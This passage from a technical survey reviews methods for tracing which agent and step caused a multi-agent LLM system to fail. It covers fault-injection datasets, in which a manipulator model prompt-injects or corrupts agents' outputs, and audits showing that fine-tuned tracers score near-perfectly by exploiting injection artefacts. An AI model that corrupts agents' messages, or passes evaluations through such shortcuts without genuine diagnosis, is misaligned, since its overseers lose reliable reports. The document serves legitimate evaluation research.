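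### Runs held out from TracerTraj

AgenTracer-8B did better on the tenth of TracerTraj that Zhang, Wang and colleagues had kept out of training. These are the step accuracies without the answer, in per cent:

| Domain | Qwen3-8B before training | Best prompted judge | AgenTracer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.15 | 14.17 (Qwen3-Coder) | 18.85 |
| Mathematics | 12.96 | 46.03 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 57.63 |
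| General tasks | 15.31 | 29.80 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 35.55 |

With the answer, the lead in mathematics grows to almost 20 points. The test sets are small here too, with 63 runs for mathematics and 56 for general tasks. The appendix lists 147 coding runs, but most of the coding scores correspond to whole numbers of runs only if there were 127. Assuming 127, the leads in the table amount to about six, seven and three runs. They are still more convincing than the results on Who&When because they all favor AgenTracer-8B.

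The held-out scores measure the tracer only on the six multi-agent systems it was trained on, with labels from the pipeline that labelled the training runs. If the scan tends to stop too early, a tracer that has learned to pick early steps will score well on the held-out runs and badly on labels made another way. The tracer may also have learned where injected errors tend to be rather than how to recognise them.

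The low score on coding is surprising, because more than half of the training runs were coding tasks. The tracer identified the right agent in 72% of coding tasks, so its difficulty was in identifying the step. In a coding team, one engineer often rewrites the same function several times, which may make it hard to tell which version was decisive.

### Feedback to working teams

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether AgenTracer-8B's diagnoses help a team succeed on three multi-agent systems, MaAS, OWL-Workforce and MetaGPT. After a failed run, the tracer read the trace without the correct answer, and the team retried the task with the tracer's written reasoning added to its instructions. The researchers repeated this for three rounds on tasks from GAIA, HumanEval+ (programming problems) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics).

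The tracer's feedback improved results in every setting, by amounts ranging from 4.8 points for OWL-Workforce on GAIA to 14.2 points for MaAS on MATH-500. Self-Refine and CRITIC, two older methods in which a language model criticises the work, did less well even though both used GPT-4.1. CRITIC lowered MaAS's score on GAIA by 4.9 points after the second round and 5.5 after the third.

Some of the gain might come from the extra attempts alone. If a team that solves 60% of its tasks retried the other 40% without feedback and recovered at the 6.9% rate that Luan and colleagues measured, its score would rise by almost 3 points. That would be over half of the smallest gain and a fifth of the largest. Other systems may recover much more or less often, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues do not report results for teams that retried without feedback. CRITIC's losses show that extra attempts don't guarantee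 a better score.

The experiment also doesn't show whether naming the right step was what helped. A comment such as "check that the file covers the right year" would help the bicycle team even if it named the wrong agent and step. A further test could feed back the diagnosis of a prompted judge such as Claude Sonnet 4, which found the labelled step about as often as the tracer did. Self-Refine and CRITIC are a weaker comparison because neither is designed to find the decisive error.

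### Scores in 2026

AgenTracer-8B no longer has the best results on Who&When. Methods that now do better include structured prompting, newer general-purpose models and classifiers that use a language model's internal activity. Jin and colleagues copied AgenTracer-8B's scores from the original paper because the model is not publicly available, so other groups cannot check how much those scores vary.

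Structured prompting breaks the diagnosis into stages. In Wang and colleagues' DCFA, a language model first lists everything in the log that looks slightly wrong. It then builds a graph connecting these deviations to other steps, linking one step to a later one only if it judges the earlier step both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It uses the graph to propose a decisive error. A second model rewrites the trace with corrections, predicts the outcome as it corrects more steps, and searches along the graph for the correction that brings the predicted outcome closest to the right answer. DCFA therefore needs the correct answer, and it never reruns the agents.

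An example from Wang and colleagues shows the weakness of imagined outcomes. A team had to find the missing character in a program written in the obscure language Unlambda. The web agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and the assistant invented a solution at step 12. DCFA chose step 12 because the model predicted that repairing step 8 or 9 would not have been enough, and the researchers count that choice as correct. The prediction may be right, but an assistant with complete definitions might have had no reason to invent a solution. Re-running the team from step 8 with complete definitions would test this.

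CHIEF, another staged method, also builds a causal graph from the log. Jin and colleagues tested it with DeepSeek V4 Flash. They did not test FALAT (Rafi and colleagues, 2026), which they describe as a search that follows the dependencies between steps.

Newer models do well without such stages. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several OpenAI and Anthropic models directly. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 each found about half of the labelled steps in the algorithm-generated runs and over a third in the hand-crafted ones.

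ReCast trains a small network rather than the language model itself. Jin and colleagues pass the trace through Qwen3.5-27B, an open model whose parameters they leave unchanged, and record its hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing each step. They also measure how far these hidden states differ from the average in successful runs. The small network, trained on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs, then scores every step, and the step with the highest score is the suspect. Unlike AgenTracer-8B, ReCast doesn't write an explanation that a team could use as feedback.

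These are the step accuracies on Who&When, in per cent:

| Method | Source of the scores | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer-8B, without the answer | Zhang, Wang and colleagues | 37.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step-by-step prompt | Jin and colleagues | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| CHIEF with DeepSeek V4 Flash | Jin and colleagues | 39.8 | 24.1 |
| DCFA with DeepSeek-R1 | Wang and colleagues | 53.2 | 22.4 |
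| DCFA with GPT-5 | Wang and colleagues | 47.6 | 24.1 |
| ReCast | Jin and colleagues | 45.4 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | Zheng and colleagues | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | Zheng and colleagues | 50.8 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | Zheng and colleagues | 46.0 | 39.3 |

Liao and colleagues' scores of 50.0% and 32.8% also belong near the top of this table. The exact order means little because the groups tested under different conditions. Zheng and colleagues' percentages correspond to 63 algorithm-generated and 28 hand-crafted runs, about half of each subset, so one hand-crafted run changes the hand-crafted score by 3.6 points. Their hand-crafted runs may also have been easier, since they average 29 steps, while Wang and colleagues report an average of 51.6 for the full subset. Still, several strong general-purpose models now score well above AgenTracer-8B without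 special training, and no method in the table finds the step that caused the failure in even 40% of the hand-crafted runs.

Zheng and colleagues also investigated why small prompted models do so badly. They recorded the hidden states of seven open models at the end of each step and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to pick out the labelled step from them. On the algorithm-generated runs, Qwen2.5-7B found 14.29% of the labelled steps with the best of three prompts, while the probe found 47.62% using the model's hidden states. They conclude that the models hold information about the faulty step that is missing from their answers. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o did much better once it no longer had to count.

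They then tried to get that information into the answer with a technique they call grafting. They identified attention heads (small components of the model that select which earlier text to use) that tended to focus on the faulty step. They then fed the step these heads focused on into other heads that influence the model's final answer. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's step accuracy on the same runs to 30.16%, about twice that of the best prompt.

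The probe's score is weaker evidence that the models identify the culprit internally. The probe learned from labelled Who&When runs, so it could have picked up patterns in the labels, such as how early the culprit usually acts, that the language model never connects with blame. Zheng and colleagues also trained a separate probe at two points in every layer, and in describing the method they do not mention using separate runs to choose the best one. With so few test runs, the best of dozens of probes will look somewhat better than it is.

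ReCast's results on other benchmarks follow the pattern AgenTracer-8B showed on TracerTraj. Jin and colleagues also trained ReCast on part of Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark, and tested it on the rest, where it found 91.42% of the labelled steps. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had no such training, found 63.58%. On Who&When, where ReCast was trained on separately collected runs, it led the same judge by about 14 points on each subset, half its lead on Who&When Pro.

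## Training labels made by inserting errors, and the shortcuts they leave

ReCast had its larger lead on Who&When Pro. Every failure in that dataset began as a successful run into which a program inserted an error, and Jin and colleagues trained ReCast on 5,006 of these runs. The training may have taught the model to diagnose failures, or only to recognise signs of an inserted error in the trace. The same doubt applies to AgenTracer, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues used fault injection to make part of its training data.

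### How Aegis makes and labels failures

*Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built a dataset of 9,533 failed runs entirely by fault injection. It started from tasks that a team of agents had solved correctly, with every agent running GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0. The teams came from six multi-agent systems, including Magentic-One and Smolagents. The tasks covered mathematics, programming, science, general knowledge and GAIA questions.

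For each successful run, the pipeline draws up several injection plans. A plan lists one or more agents and the kinds of error each should make. Another language model, the manipulator, then interferes when a listed agent takes its turn. It picks one of two methods at random:

- Prompt injection: the manipulator changes what the agent reads before it acts, so that the agent makes the mistake itself.
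- Response corruption: the manipulator replaces the agent's output with a faulty one.

Suppose the bicycle-theft team had found the 2024 file and correctly answered "Old Town". With prompt injection, the manipulator might tell the web searcher that any recent year will do. With response corruption, it might replace the web searcher's message with one that delivers the 2023 file. If the team then gives a wrong answer, the pipeline keeps the run and uses the plan as its label. Otherwise, it discards the run.

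An Aegis label contains the agent and the kind of error but not the step. From a model trained on these labels, an engineer could learn that the web searcher failed to check its file, but not in which of its thirty turns the error occurred. The labels also don't follow the rule of the earliest sufficient correction. If a plan calls for errors in both the web searcher and the coder, the label includes both agents, even if either error alone would have made the team fail.

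Kong and colleagues fixed the temperature and the random seed so that any failure would result from the injected error. Some randomness can remain even at temperature 0, so some of the teams may have failed for other reasons.

The researchers trained models on these runs in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model reads a trace and learns to reproduce its label. In reinforcement learning, the model earns full credit for each correct pair of agent and error kind, and partial credit if only one of the two is correct. It loses points for false accusations, repeated answers and lists more than twice as long as the label. In contrastive learning, the model learns to represent each successful run differently from several sabotaged versions of it.

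Training substantially improved attribution on runs from Aegis and on Who&When. Kong and colleagues report that several of their fine-tuned models matched or beat proprietary models about ten times as large.

When an answer can name several agents, the choice of measure matters a lot. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 600 Aegis runs and compared it with a rule that blames every agent in the team. One of the benchmark's measures is micro-F1, which combines the share of accused agents who are guilty with the share of guilty agents who are accused. GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% on it and the rule 49.2%. When an answer counted only if it named exactly the guilty agents, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and the rule 1.5%.

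Some labelled names also differed from the names in the trace by a capital letter or a space. Correcting these gave GPT-4.1 a lead of 4.3 points on micro-F1, still far less than its lead on exact answers. The exact measure is more useful, because a model that names every agent as the cause doesn't help an engineer. The deductions in Kong and colleagues' reward probably keep their reinforcement-learned models from naming every agent, but a good micro-F1 score would not prove it.

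### Replaying the prefix in Who&When Pro

Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Who&When Pro*, inserted errors under tighter control. Their benchmark has 12,326 failed runs from 26 sets of tasks and 15 agent frameworks. It includes image and video tasks as well as text, and single agents as well as teams. Each label gives the responsible agent, the step and one of 18 kinds of error. The pipeline makes a failure in four stages:

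1. It replays a successful run exactly, up to a chosen step.
2. At that step, it adds an instruction to the agent's prompt so that the agent makes an error.
3. It lets the system continue from the next step.
4. It keeps the run only if the final result changes from success to failure.

Exact replay is meant to keep the steps before the error unchanged. Suppose an injector is used to make the bicycle team's coder add up the districts wrongly. If the whole team restarts, the web searcher may download the 2023 file. The team would then have failed even with a perfect coder, but the label would still name the coder. Exact replay prevents this by keeping the web searcher's successful download in place.

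Liu and colleagues make this argument against both Aegis and AgenTracer. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that nobody has reported how often such drift happens. It may be rare in Aegis, which uses a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed. Whether it affects AgenTracer depends on the implementation, because AgenTracer's published algorithm has the agents continue from the altered step rather than restarting them.

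Who&When Pro rebuilds its prefixes from stored tool results and aborts any replay that raises an exception. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that it does not measure how often its replays agree with the original runs. Even with a perfect prefix, the continuation could still vary by chance.

### What a tracer could learn instead of diagnosis

During training, a tracer earns the same reward whether it finds an inserted error by comparing the web searcher's file with the user's request or by noticing that one message has an odd style. Inserted errors allow several such shortcuts. In AgenTracer's dataset, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the injected errors, regardless of which model the agents used. In Aegis, the manipulator runs at temperature 0.7 and the agents at 0, so a corrupted message may be worded differently from the messages around it. An injector may also favour certain steps or agents.

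Ordinary failures lack these signs. When a web searcher downloads the wrong file without any injected error, it reports the mistake in the same style as the rest of its output. A tracer that had learned to rely on these signs would do well on held-out runs from the same pipeline but fail on runs with ordinary errors, which are the ones engineers care about.

### Naming a step by its position

The simplest shortcut is to choose a step without reading the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, measured how well this works. They scored three rules, which always name the first, the middle or the last step, on 14 sets of runs from five benchmarks. They propose that researchers report how far a method exceeds the best of these rules. These are some of their results:

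| Failed runs | Number | Best rule | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, Llama 3.1 8B | 110 | Last | 96% |
| τ-bench airline, Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | Last | 88% |
| τ-bench airline, Llama 3.1 70B | 39 | Last | 67% |
| τ-bench airline, Gemma 2 27B | 27 | Last | 41% |
| τ-bench airline, Qwen2.5 7B | 47 | Last | 15% |
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 126 | First | 16% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 58 | Last | 12% |
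| SWE-bench Verified | 120 | Middle | 5% |

The very high scores all come from runs that Naagarajan and Streif collected and labelled themselves. In τ-bench, a single agent serves a simulated airline or retail customer, and success depends on the final state of a database. To find the decisive step, the researchers used replay to check, after each change the agent had made to the database, whether the correct actions could still produce the required final state. The decisive step was the earliest change that made this impossible, a definition close to Chen and colleagues' rule about inevitable failure.

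Most of the failed agents had made no such change. They had stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still achievable. For these runs, Naagarajan and Streif labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. They checked 596 failures by replay and confirmed a decisive step in only 66 (11%). In the confirmed failures, the labelled steps were closer to the middle of the run, and the position rules did little better than chance.

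The 96% score therefore results from how the researchers labelled agents that give up. This labelling also makes judges look worse than they are. Mistral-Small-24B, a mid-sized open model, found 41% of the labelled steps in the 34 airline runs by Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers told it to treat the point of giving up as decisive, it found 85%.

Position matters much less on Who&When. Always naming the last step beats the original GPT-4o judges on the hand-crafted runs, but AgenTracer-8B scores well above the best position rule on each subset, so position alone doesn't explain its scores. Comparing it with a rule that always names the first step would be informative on AgenTracer's own held-out runs, because the forward scan may label that step too often. The comparison would need only the labels and the lengths of the runs.

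Guessing by position works better on Who&When Pro. Xu and Gao found that on its video tasks, always naming the final step was right 63.3% of the time, averaged over two agent systems, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4.1.

### Signs of the insertion in Who&When Pro

Xu and Gao also found cues in the text runs, which are features that predict the label without any comparison between steps. Their clearest case is ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text-based household game. It accounts for 311 of the benchmark's runs, each 30 steps long. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning continues through the step with the error and then stops. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is therefore right 99.7% of the time, without using the content of the reasoning.

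The pipeline causes this gap because it does not record ALFAgent's reasoning after inserting an error and resuming the run. Recording it would presumably be an easy fix.

The wording of the faulty step is another cue. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scores each step by the words in it, with no access to the other steps or the task. It picked the faulty step in all 311 ALFAgent runs. In 3,276 runs from Smolagents, where the reasoning continues to the end in almost every run, it picked the faulty step 95.2% of the time from the reasoning alone. It gave the most weight to common words such as "already", "so" and "now".

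One ALFAgent error shows why these scores are suspicious. The agent declares that a book is ready to be placed, although it noted at an earlier step that the book was not there. A reader should need both steps to see the mistake, but the classifier identified it from one. Xu and Gao acknowledge that an inserted error may sometimes state the mistake plainly enough for a careful reader to spot it from that step alone. Their tests can't distinguish such cases from those where the classifier detects traces of the injection.

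To test whether judges use this cue in the data, Xu and Gao had another model write plausible reasoning for the empty steps after each ALFAgent error. This extended the reasoning to step 30 without moving the error. They ran the test on prompted judges and on two small open models that they had fine-tuned on the ALFAgent labels, training each model twice.

| Judge | Step accuracy on original runs | Change after adding reasoning |
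|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 58.8% | −4.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 57.2% | −9.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7% to 100% | −30.9 and −35.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 99.7% to 100% | −97.7 and −99.0 points |

The fine-tuned models had learned to look for the end of the reasoning. Before fine-tuning, the added text lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by only 4.5 points, so the text was not especially confusing in itself. After fine-tuning, the models seldom moved their answer as far as step 30, but every answer that became wrong named a step after the error. The larger model kept about two thirds of its accuracy, so it had probably learned something besides the gap, possibly the cue in the wording.

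This is direct evidence that training on inserted errors can produce a tracer with a near-perfect score and little ability to diagnose. It comes from one agent system with an unusually obvious cue, and tracers trained on other datasets may rely less on shortcuts. But the problem was not apparent from the original scores. A model with 1.5 billion parameters beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points, which could easily have been mistaken for a success of specialised training.

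ReCast's 91.42% on Who&When Pro looks less impressive because a classifier that can't compare steps found more than 95% of the errors in the Smolagents runs, which make up just over half of the 6,257 text runs. Jin and colleagues kept runs of the same task together when they split the data, so ReCast could not benefit from having seen a test task in training, but this did not prevent it from using a cue that appears across all tasks.

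### Inserted errors and natural failures

AFTraj, a benchmark of coding, mathematics and agentic tasks, allows a comparison between inserted errors and mistakes that agents made on their own. Its main test has 108 failures with inserted errors and 55 natural ones. A method sees the run one turn at a time and has to name the faulty turn when it first raises an alarm. Xu and Gao compared trained classifiers with prompted judges and got these accuracies, in per cent:

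| Method | Inserted errors | Natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier reading the words of one turn | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| Classifier on Qwen3-8B's hidden states | 77.8 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 48.1 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted | 63.9 | 54.5 |

Both trained classifiers were much better on inserted errors but well behind the prompted judges on natural failures. The hidden-state classifier, which is similar in kind to ReCast, has the best overall score on AFTraj only because two thirds of the failures are inserted.

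The kind of task may explain part of the gap, because every coding failure in the test is inserted and most agentic failures are natural. Among the 68 agentic failures alone, the hidden-state classifier's gap shrinks from 46.9 points to 8.5, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. In a larger comparison of 468 agentic failures, a classifier given the words of each turn scored 64.2% on inserted errors, against 44.6% for one given only features such as the turn's position and length. On natural failures, the classifier given the words did slightly worse, at 58.1% against 63.1%. The wording therefore helps to identify inserted errors even when the kind of task stays the same.

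Kong and colleagues argue that their errors are realistic because the 14 kinds come from MAST, a classification that other researchers developed from more than 150 natural failures. It includes agents that depart from their role, withhold information or skip a check. This is a good reason to think that Aegis covers errors that real teams make, but it is a weaker answer to the audits. A realistic kind of error can still be written in an unrealistic way, and the gap in ALFAgent's reasoning is unrelated to the kind of error.

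Results on Who&When are a better defence because its failures are natural and contain no signs of an inserted error for a tracer to use. Training on Aegis and AgenTracer's training both improved results on Who&When. Part of AgenTracer's gain may have come from learning how to number steps and which error to report, but those skills are useful on natural failures too.

Inserted errors are also easier to label, because the pipeline records where it put them. *LongRCA Bench* contains 1,140 natural failures from long tasks such as repairing software, but someone has to work out where each natural failure began. Ma and colleagues' doubts about the Who&When labels show how uncertain that can be. A sensible compromise would be to train on inserted errors and test on natural ones. Benchmarks like Who&When Pro are also still useful for comparing prompted judges, whose performance dropped only slightly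 when Xu and Gao moved the ALFAgent cue.

### Training only on successful runs

Another option is to train without labelled failures. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model called OAT, trained on only 100 successful runs. OAT learns how a successful run normally develops, then looks for steps in a failed run that depart from that pattern. Because its training data contains no inserted errors, OAT can't learn shortcuts from the way errors were inserted.

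OAT works on a language model's hidden states. Yeh and colleagues summarise each step t as a list of numbers, h(t), and do the same for the user's request. They place the steps at equal intervals between time 0 and time 1 and draw a smooth curve X through them. A small neural network f then updates an internal state z as it moves along the curve:

z(u) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵘ f(v, z(v)) dX(v)

The starting state z(0) comes from the user's request. The dX(v) means that z changes according to how the curve moves at each moment, so a sudden turn in the run affects the state directly. This type of model is a neural controlled differential equation. A further calculation turns z back into a reconstruction ĥ(t) of each step, and the anomaly score of a step is the squared distance between the two:

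e(t) = ‖h(t) − ĥ(t)‖²

Training makes these distances small on successful runs, so a high score means that a model trained on such runs reconstructs the step badly. It doesn't mean that the step was hard to predict in advance, because OAT uses the real step when reconstructing it. OAT flags either a fixed number of the highest-scoring steps or every step above a threshold, which Yeh and colleagues set using other successful runs. They also added a gate that dampens unfamiliar movements of the curve, so that a new type of task does not make every step look wrong.

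Yeh and colleagues trained OAT on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that require tools, and tested it on failed runs from MCP-Atlas and Who&When. They report F1 scores 20% higher than prompted methods on MCP-Atlas and 7% higher on Who&When. OAT beat judges including GPT-5 and was 200 to 5,000 times faster. The smaller gain on Who&When is still notable because OAT's training data included neither failures nor tasks from that benchmark.

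These scores are not comparable with the step accuracies of AgenTracer-8B or ReCast. Yeh and colleagues count a step as responsible if it contains an error that nobody later corrects and that contributes to the failure. A run can have several such steps, and correcting one of them does not necessarily make the run succeed. This definition suits failures with more than one cause, which AgenTracer's scan leaves unlabelled. But a high score is then weaker evidence of which single repair would have made the team succeed.

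A step can also be unusual without being wrong. In the bicycle run, OAT might rate the crash at step 4 as more unusual than the web searcher's confident message at step 2. If the successful runs include many crashes that a coder later fixed, OAT might treat the crash as normal. OAT could find step 2 only if the hidden states reflected the mismatch between the year in the request and the year in the file.

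Naagarajan and Streif built a simpler detector on the same principle, which measures how far each step's hidden state lies from the average in successful runs. Given one failed and one successful τ-bench run, it would rank the failed run as more abnormal about 79% of the time. But on the three sets where the last-step rule did best, its most abnormal step was the labelled one in only 12% to 53% of failures. Most of those labels marked the point where the agent gave up, so the detector may have found the original mistake even when it missed the labelled step.

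*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) proposes learning from failed runs without step labels, partly because a reference built from successful runs has to be checked and can go out of date. If the bicycle team switched to a new language model, its ordinary steps might look unusual, and an engineer would need to collect new successful runs.

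## DoVer, REFLECT and CausalFlow: testing a suspected step by editing it

Ma and colleagues doubted 14 of the 29 Who&When labels they re-read, and they built DoVer ("do-then-verify") to test a suspected step by editing it rather than rely on such labels. Some of the 14 runs had more than one problem:

- In nine runs, the team had made several attempts at the task, each with mistakes of its own.
- In five, two agents shared the fault.
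- In seven, there was no clear error at the labelled step.

In one run, the team had to identify a Chicago building from an entry on NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day website and name its architects. In the first of four attempts, the web agent, WebSurfer, scrolled through the archive without reaching the right entry. In the second, the orchestrator told WebSurfer to pick a year in the site's calendar. The calendar had no control for that, and WebSurfer clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. The third attempt was much like the first, and a content filter ended the fourth by blocking a call to the language model. The step labeled as the cause of the failure is step 32, in the first attempt, when WebSurfer was scrolling.

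That label could still be right. If better scrolling at step 32 would have led to the right answer, the later attempts don't matter under the rule of the earliest sufficient correction. But nobody had tested whether it would have, and each later attempt was another chance for the run to succeed.

Even among the 15 labels that Ma and colleagues accepted, five mark the step where a content filter blocked a model call. An engineer would deal with that by changing the filter or trying again, not by correcting an agent.

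Ma and colleagues therefore measure whether editing the suspected step turns the failure into a success, instead of trying to match labels.

### How DoVer tests a suspect

DoVer has four stages. In the main experiments, GPT-4o carries out the first three:

1. **Split the run.** The model marks every step where the team made or revised its overall plan. Each attempt lasts from one of these steps to the next.
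2. **Name a suspect in each attempt.** The model picks one agent and one step and gives a reason. It sees the correct answer to the task and a summary of the earlier attempts.
3. **Write an edit.** The model writes the smallest change that should fix the fault. It sees the suspected step, the two steps before it and the correct answer, which it must not reveal in the edit.
4. **Replay.** A program restores the team to its saved state at that point, inserts the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each edit.

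The published Who&When logs contain only the agents' messages, which are not enough to restore a run. Ma and colleagues therefore reran the same tasks with Magentic-One, saved the state after every step and used the new failures instead.

DoVer edits only the orchestrator's messages, either its plan or an instruction to another agent. If the suspect is WebSurfer, DoVer rewrites the instruction WebSurfer received. This avoids changing the agents' code but makes the test less specific. In the bicycle-theft run, if the suspect were the web searcher at step 2, DoVer would edit the orchestrator's request at step 1, perhaps to "Download the 2024 file and check the dates in it." If the team then answered correctly, the web searcher might have been careless, or the original request might have been too vague, so the result could not settle a case where two agents may share the fault.

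Like AgenTracer's analyser, the editing model could leak hints about the answer, and Ma and colleagues do not report checking the edits for this.

### The four verdicts

After the three continuations, DoVer gives a verdict on the suspect. Besides counting successes, it uses GPT-5 to judge whether the agents carried out the edit and how much closer they came to a solution. For the second judgement, a language model condenses a human solution of the task into at most five milestones, such as finding the right document. Progress is then

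(milestones reached after the edit − milestones reached in the original run) / number of milestones

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Validated | At least two of the three runs succeed |
| Partially validated | Fewer than two succeed, but in at least two the agents carry out the edit and make 20% more progress |
| Refuted | Fewer than two succeed, and in at least two the agents carry out the edit but progress does not exceed 20% |
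| Inconclusive | Any other result |

With five milestones, a gain of one milestone is exactly 20%, which meets the printed conditions for both "partially validated" and "refuted". Ma and colleagues describe the threshold as an advance of one milestone, so they presumably count this gain as "partially validated".

A more important gap is that DoVer can label a suspicion "validated" even if the agents never carried out the edit. Its check on whether they followed the edit guards only against false refutations. If the bicycle team ignored the advice to check the dates but clicked on the right file in two of three runs, DoVer would count the suspicion as confirmed.

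### A file already open and a missing scroll tool

DoVer refuted one suspicion on a question about Tri-Rail, a commuter railway in Florida. The agents had to find the train that carried the most passengers on 27 May 2019 and say when it was due at Pompano Beach. DoVer suspected that WebSurfer had failed at one step because it could not find a data file, but WebSurfer had already opened that file. DoVer edited the step to instruct WebSurfer to open the file. The agents followed the instruction, but the runs still failed. This refutation is convincing because lack of access to the file evidently didn't cause the failure.

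Other refutations may be less clear, because a suspected step can be the right one even if the edit doesn't repair it well enough. The prompt that DoVer uses to review a failed replay puts a wrong location and an insufficient fix in the same category. Even when the repair is complete, a separate error later in the run can still make it fail.

In one inconclusive case, the agents had to find a paper linked at the bottom of a *Universe Today* article and report the number of a NASA award mentioned in the paper. DoVer's edit told WebSurfer to jump to the end of the article and look for research links. WebSurfer had no tool for jumping to the end, so it scrolled down one page, did not reach the links and made no further progress.

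The failure is little evidence for or against the suspicion, because WebSurfer could not do what the edit asked. The edit was also an odd test because it addressed slow scrolling, whereas DoVer's diagnosis was that the orchestrator had got stuck in planning and never called on WebSurfer.

Ma and colleagues then gave WebSurfer a tool for scrolling to the bottom and improved its handling of PDF files. With DoVer's edits, the improved team solved this task and two others that had been inconclusive. The useful finding for an engineer was therefore that WebSurfer lacked a tool, which no correction to a message could have supplied. Ma and colleagues do not report whether the improved team could solve the three tasks without the edits, so it is unclear how much the edits still contributed.

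### Success rates and verdicts

DoVer's main measure is the share of continued runs that succeed. Ma and colleagues tested DoVer with Magentic-One on three sets of tasks. They also used an agent team called MathChat on GSMPlus, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Tasks | Solved before any edit | Edits tested | Runs that succeeded after an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench tasks from Who&When | 2 of 28 | 72 | 17.6% |
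| GAIA tasks from Who&When | 3 of 29 | 99 | 17.6% |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 19 of 45 | 63 | 27.5% |
| GSMPlus | 2,186 of 2,400 | 198 | 49.0% |

These percentages are shares of edits, not of failed tasks. A GAIA task from Who&When had about four edits on average, and DoVer could rescue it with one edit and fail with the other three. The table also leaves out failures where the model wrongly decided that no mistake had occurred and so proposed no edit. On GSMPlus, 73 of the 214 failed tasks received no edit.

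The verdicts for the three Magentic-One sets are below, in per cent. Ma and colleagues report no verdicts for GSMPlus, which has no human solutions to take milestones from.

| Tasks | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench tasks from Who&When | 15.3 | 4.2 | 13.9 | 66.7 |
| GAIA tasks from Who&When | 16.2 | 5.1 | 21.2 | 57.6 |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 34.9 | 12.7 | 23.8 | 28.6 |

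Across the three sets, 123 of the 234 edits (53%) were inconclusive. DoVer verified or falsified most hypotheses only on the easier GAIA tasks, although Ma and colleagues' conclusion makes the claim without that limit. On the harder tasks, an engineer would usually do three re-runs and still not know whether the suspected step was responsible.

DoVer did much better than two methods that try to repair a run at its end. Ma and colleagues adapted Self-Refine to rewrite the final answer, and CRITIC to give the team feedback and one more round of work. Neither method rescued any of the 26 failed GAIA tasks from Who&When. Ma and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the long, confused stretch of messages between the original mistake and the final answer. However, DoVer also had many more chances to succeed, with nearly twelve continuations per task (about four edits, each run three times).

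### What a rescued run is evidence for

In the NASA task, DoVer replaced WebSurfer's scrolling with an instruction to search the archive for the first week of August 2015 and look for "city lights" or "horizon". The team found a picture that mentioned the city of Marquette, moved on to the Marquette Building in Chicago and correctly named Holabird as the architect. DoVer counted the suspicion as validated.

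Even if the edit caused the success, edits at other steps might also have worked. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each make the same failed task succeed, and they give this as a reason not to look for a single cause. Canale and Soulis make a similar point about replay in general, noting that an effective intervention may or may not target the earliest cause of a failure.

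This may not matter to an engineer who only wants a working system, since any reliable repair will do. It matters more to one who will use the result to decide which agent to retrain or replace, because a detailed instruction can compensate for a weak web searcher in one task and leave it just as weak in the next.

A re-run may also succeed by chance rather than because of the edit. Ma and colleagues ran each edit three times to reduce the effect of randomness, but two chance successes are enough for a "validated" verdict. Neither their main experiments nor their appendices include a placebo re-run, with the original message left in place.

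Some teams might have recovered without an edit. In 12 of the 29 Who&When runs that Ma and colleagues re-read, a content filter blocked a model call. A second attempt may avoid the block whatever the edit contains. Success rates after an edit also rise with the share of tasks the team originally solved, from 17.6% on the two hardest sets to 49.0% on GSMPlus, where MathChat had solved 91% of the problems. A team that usually solves this kind of problem may well solve a failed one on a second try. The same pattern would appear if edits worked better on easy tasks, so the success rates alone cannot separate the two explanations.

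Better editing models seem to succeed more often, which is a little indirect evidence that the content of the edits matters. On the GAIA tasks from Who&When, the success rate was 11.3% with Qwen3-8B in place of GPT-4o, and 16.9% with Qwen3-32B. Adding three worked examples to Qwen3-8B's prompt raised its rate to 14.3%. But the examples added only about seven successes in 231 runs, which could be chance, and the models did not all propose edits for the same attempts. Even without the examples, Qwen3-8B reached almost two thirds of GPT-4o's rate. This might mean that simple edits are often enough, or that many of the successes did not depend on the edit.

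### REFLECT: revising the diagnosis after the replay

DoVer uses a replay to accept or reject a suspect. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the replay to improve the diagnosis. It deals with silent failures, in which an agent appears to finish its task normally but has gone wrong on the way. A language model called the auditor reads the trace and identifies a candidate step. REFLECT then replays the run with a patch written for that diagnosis. If the result changes from wrong to right, the auditor compares the failed and rescued runs to decide on its final answer.

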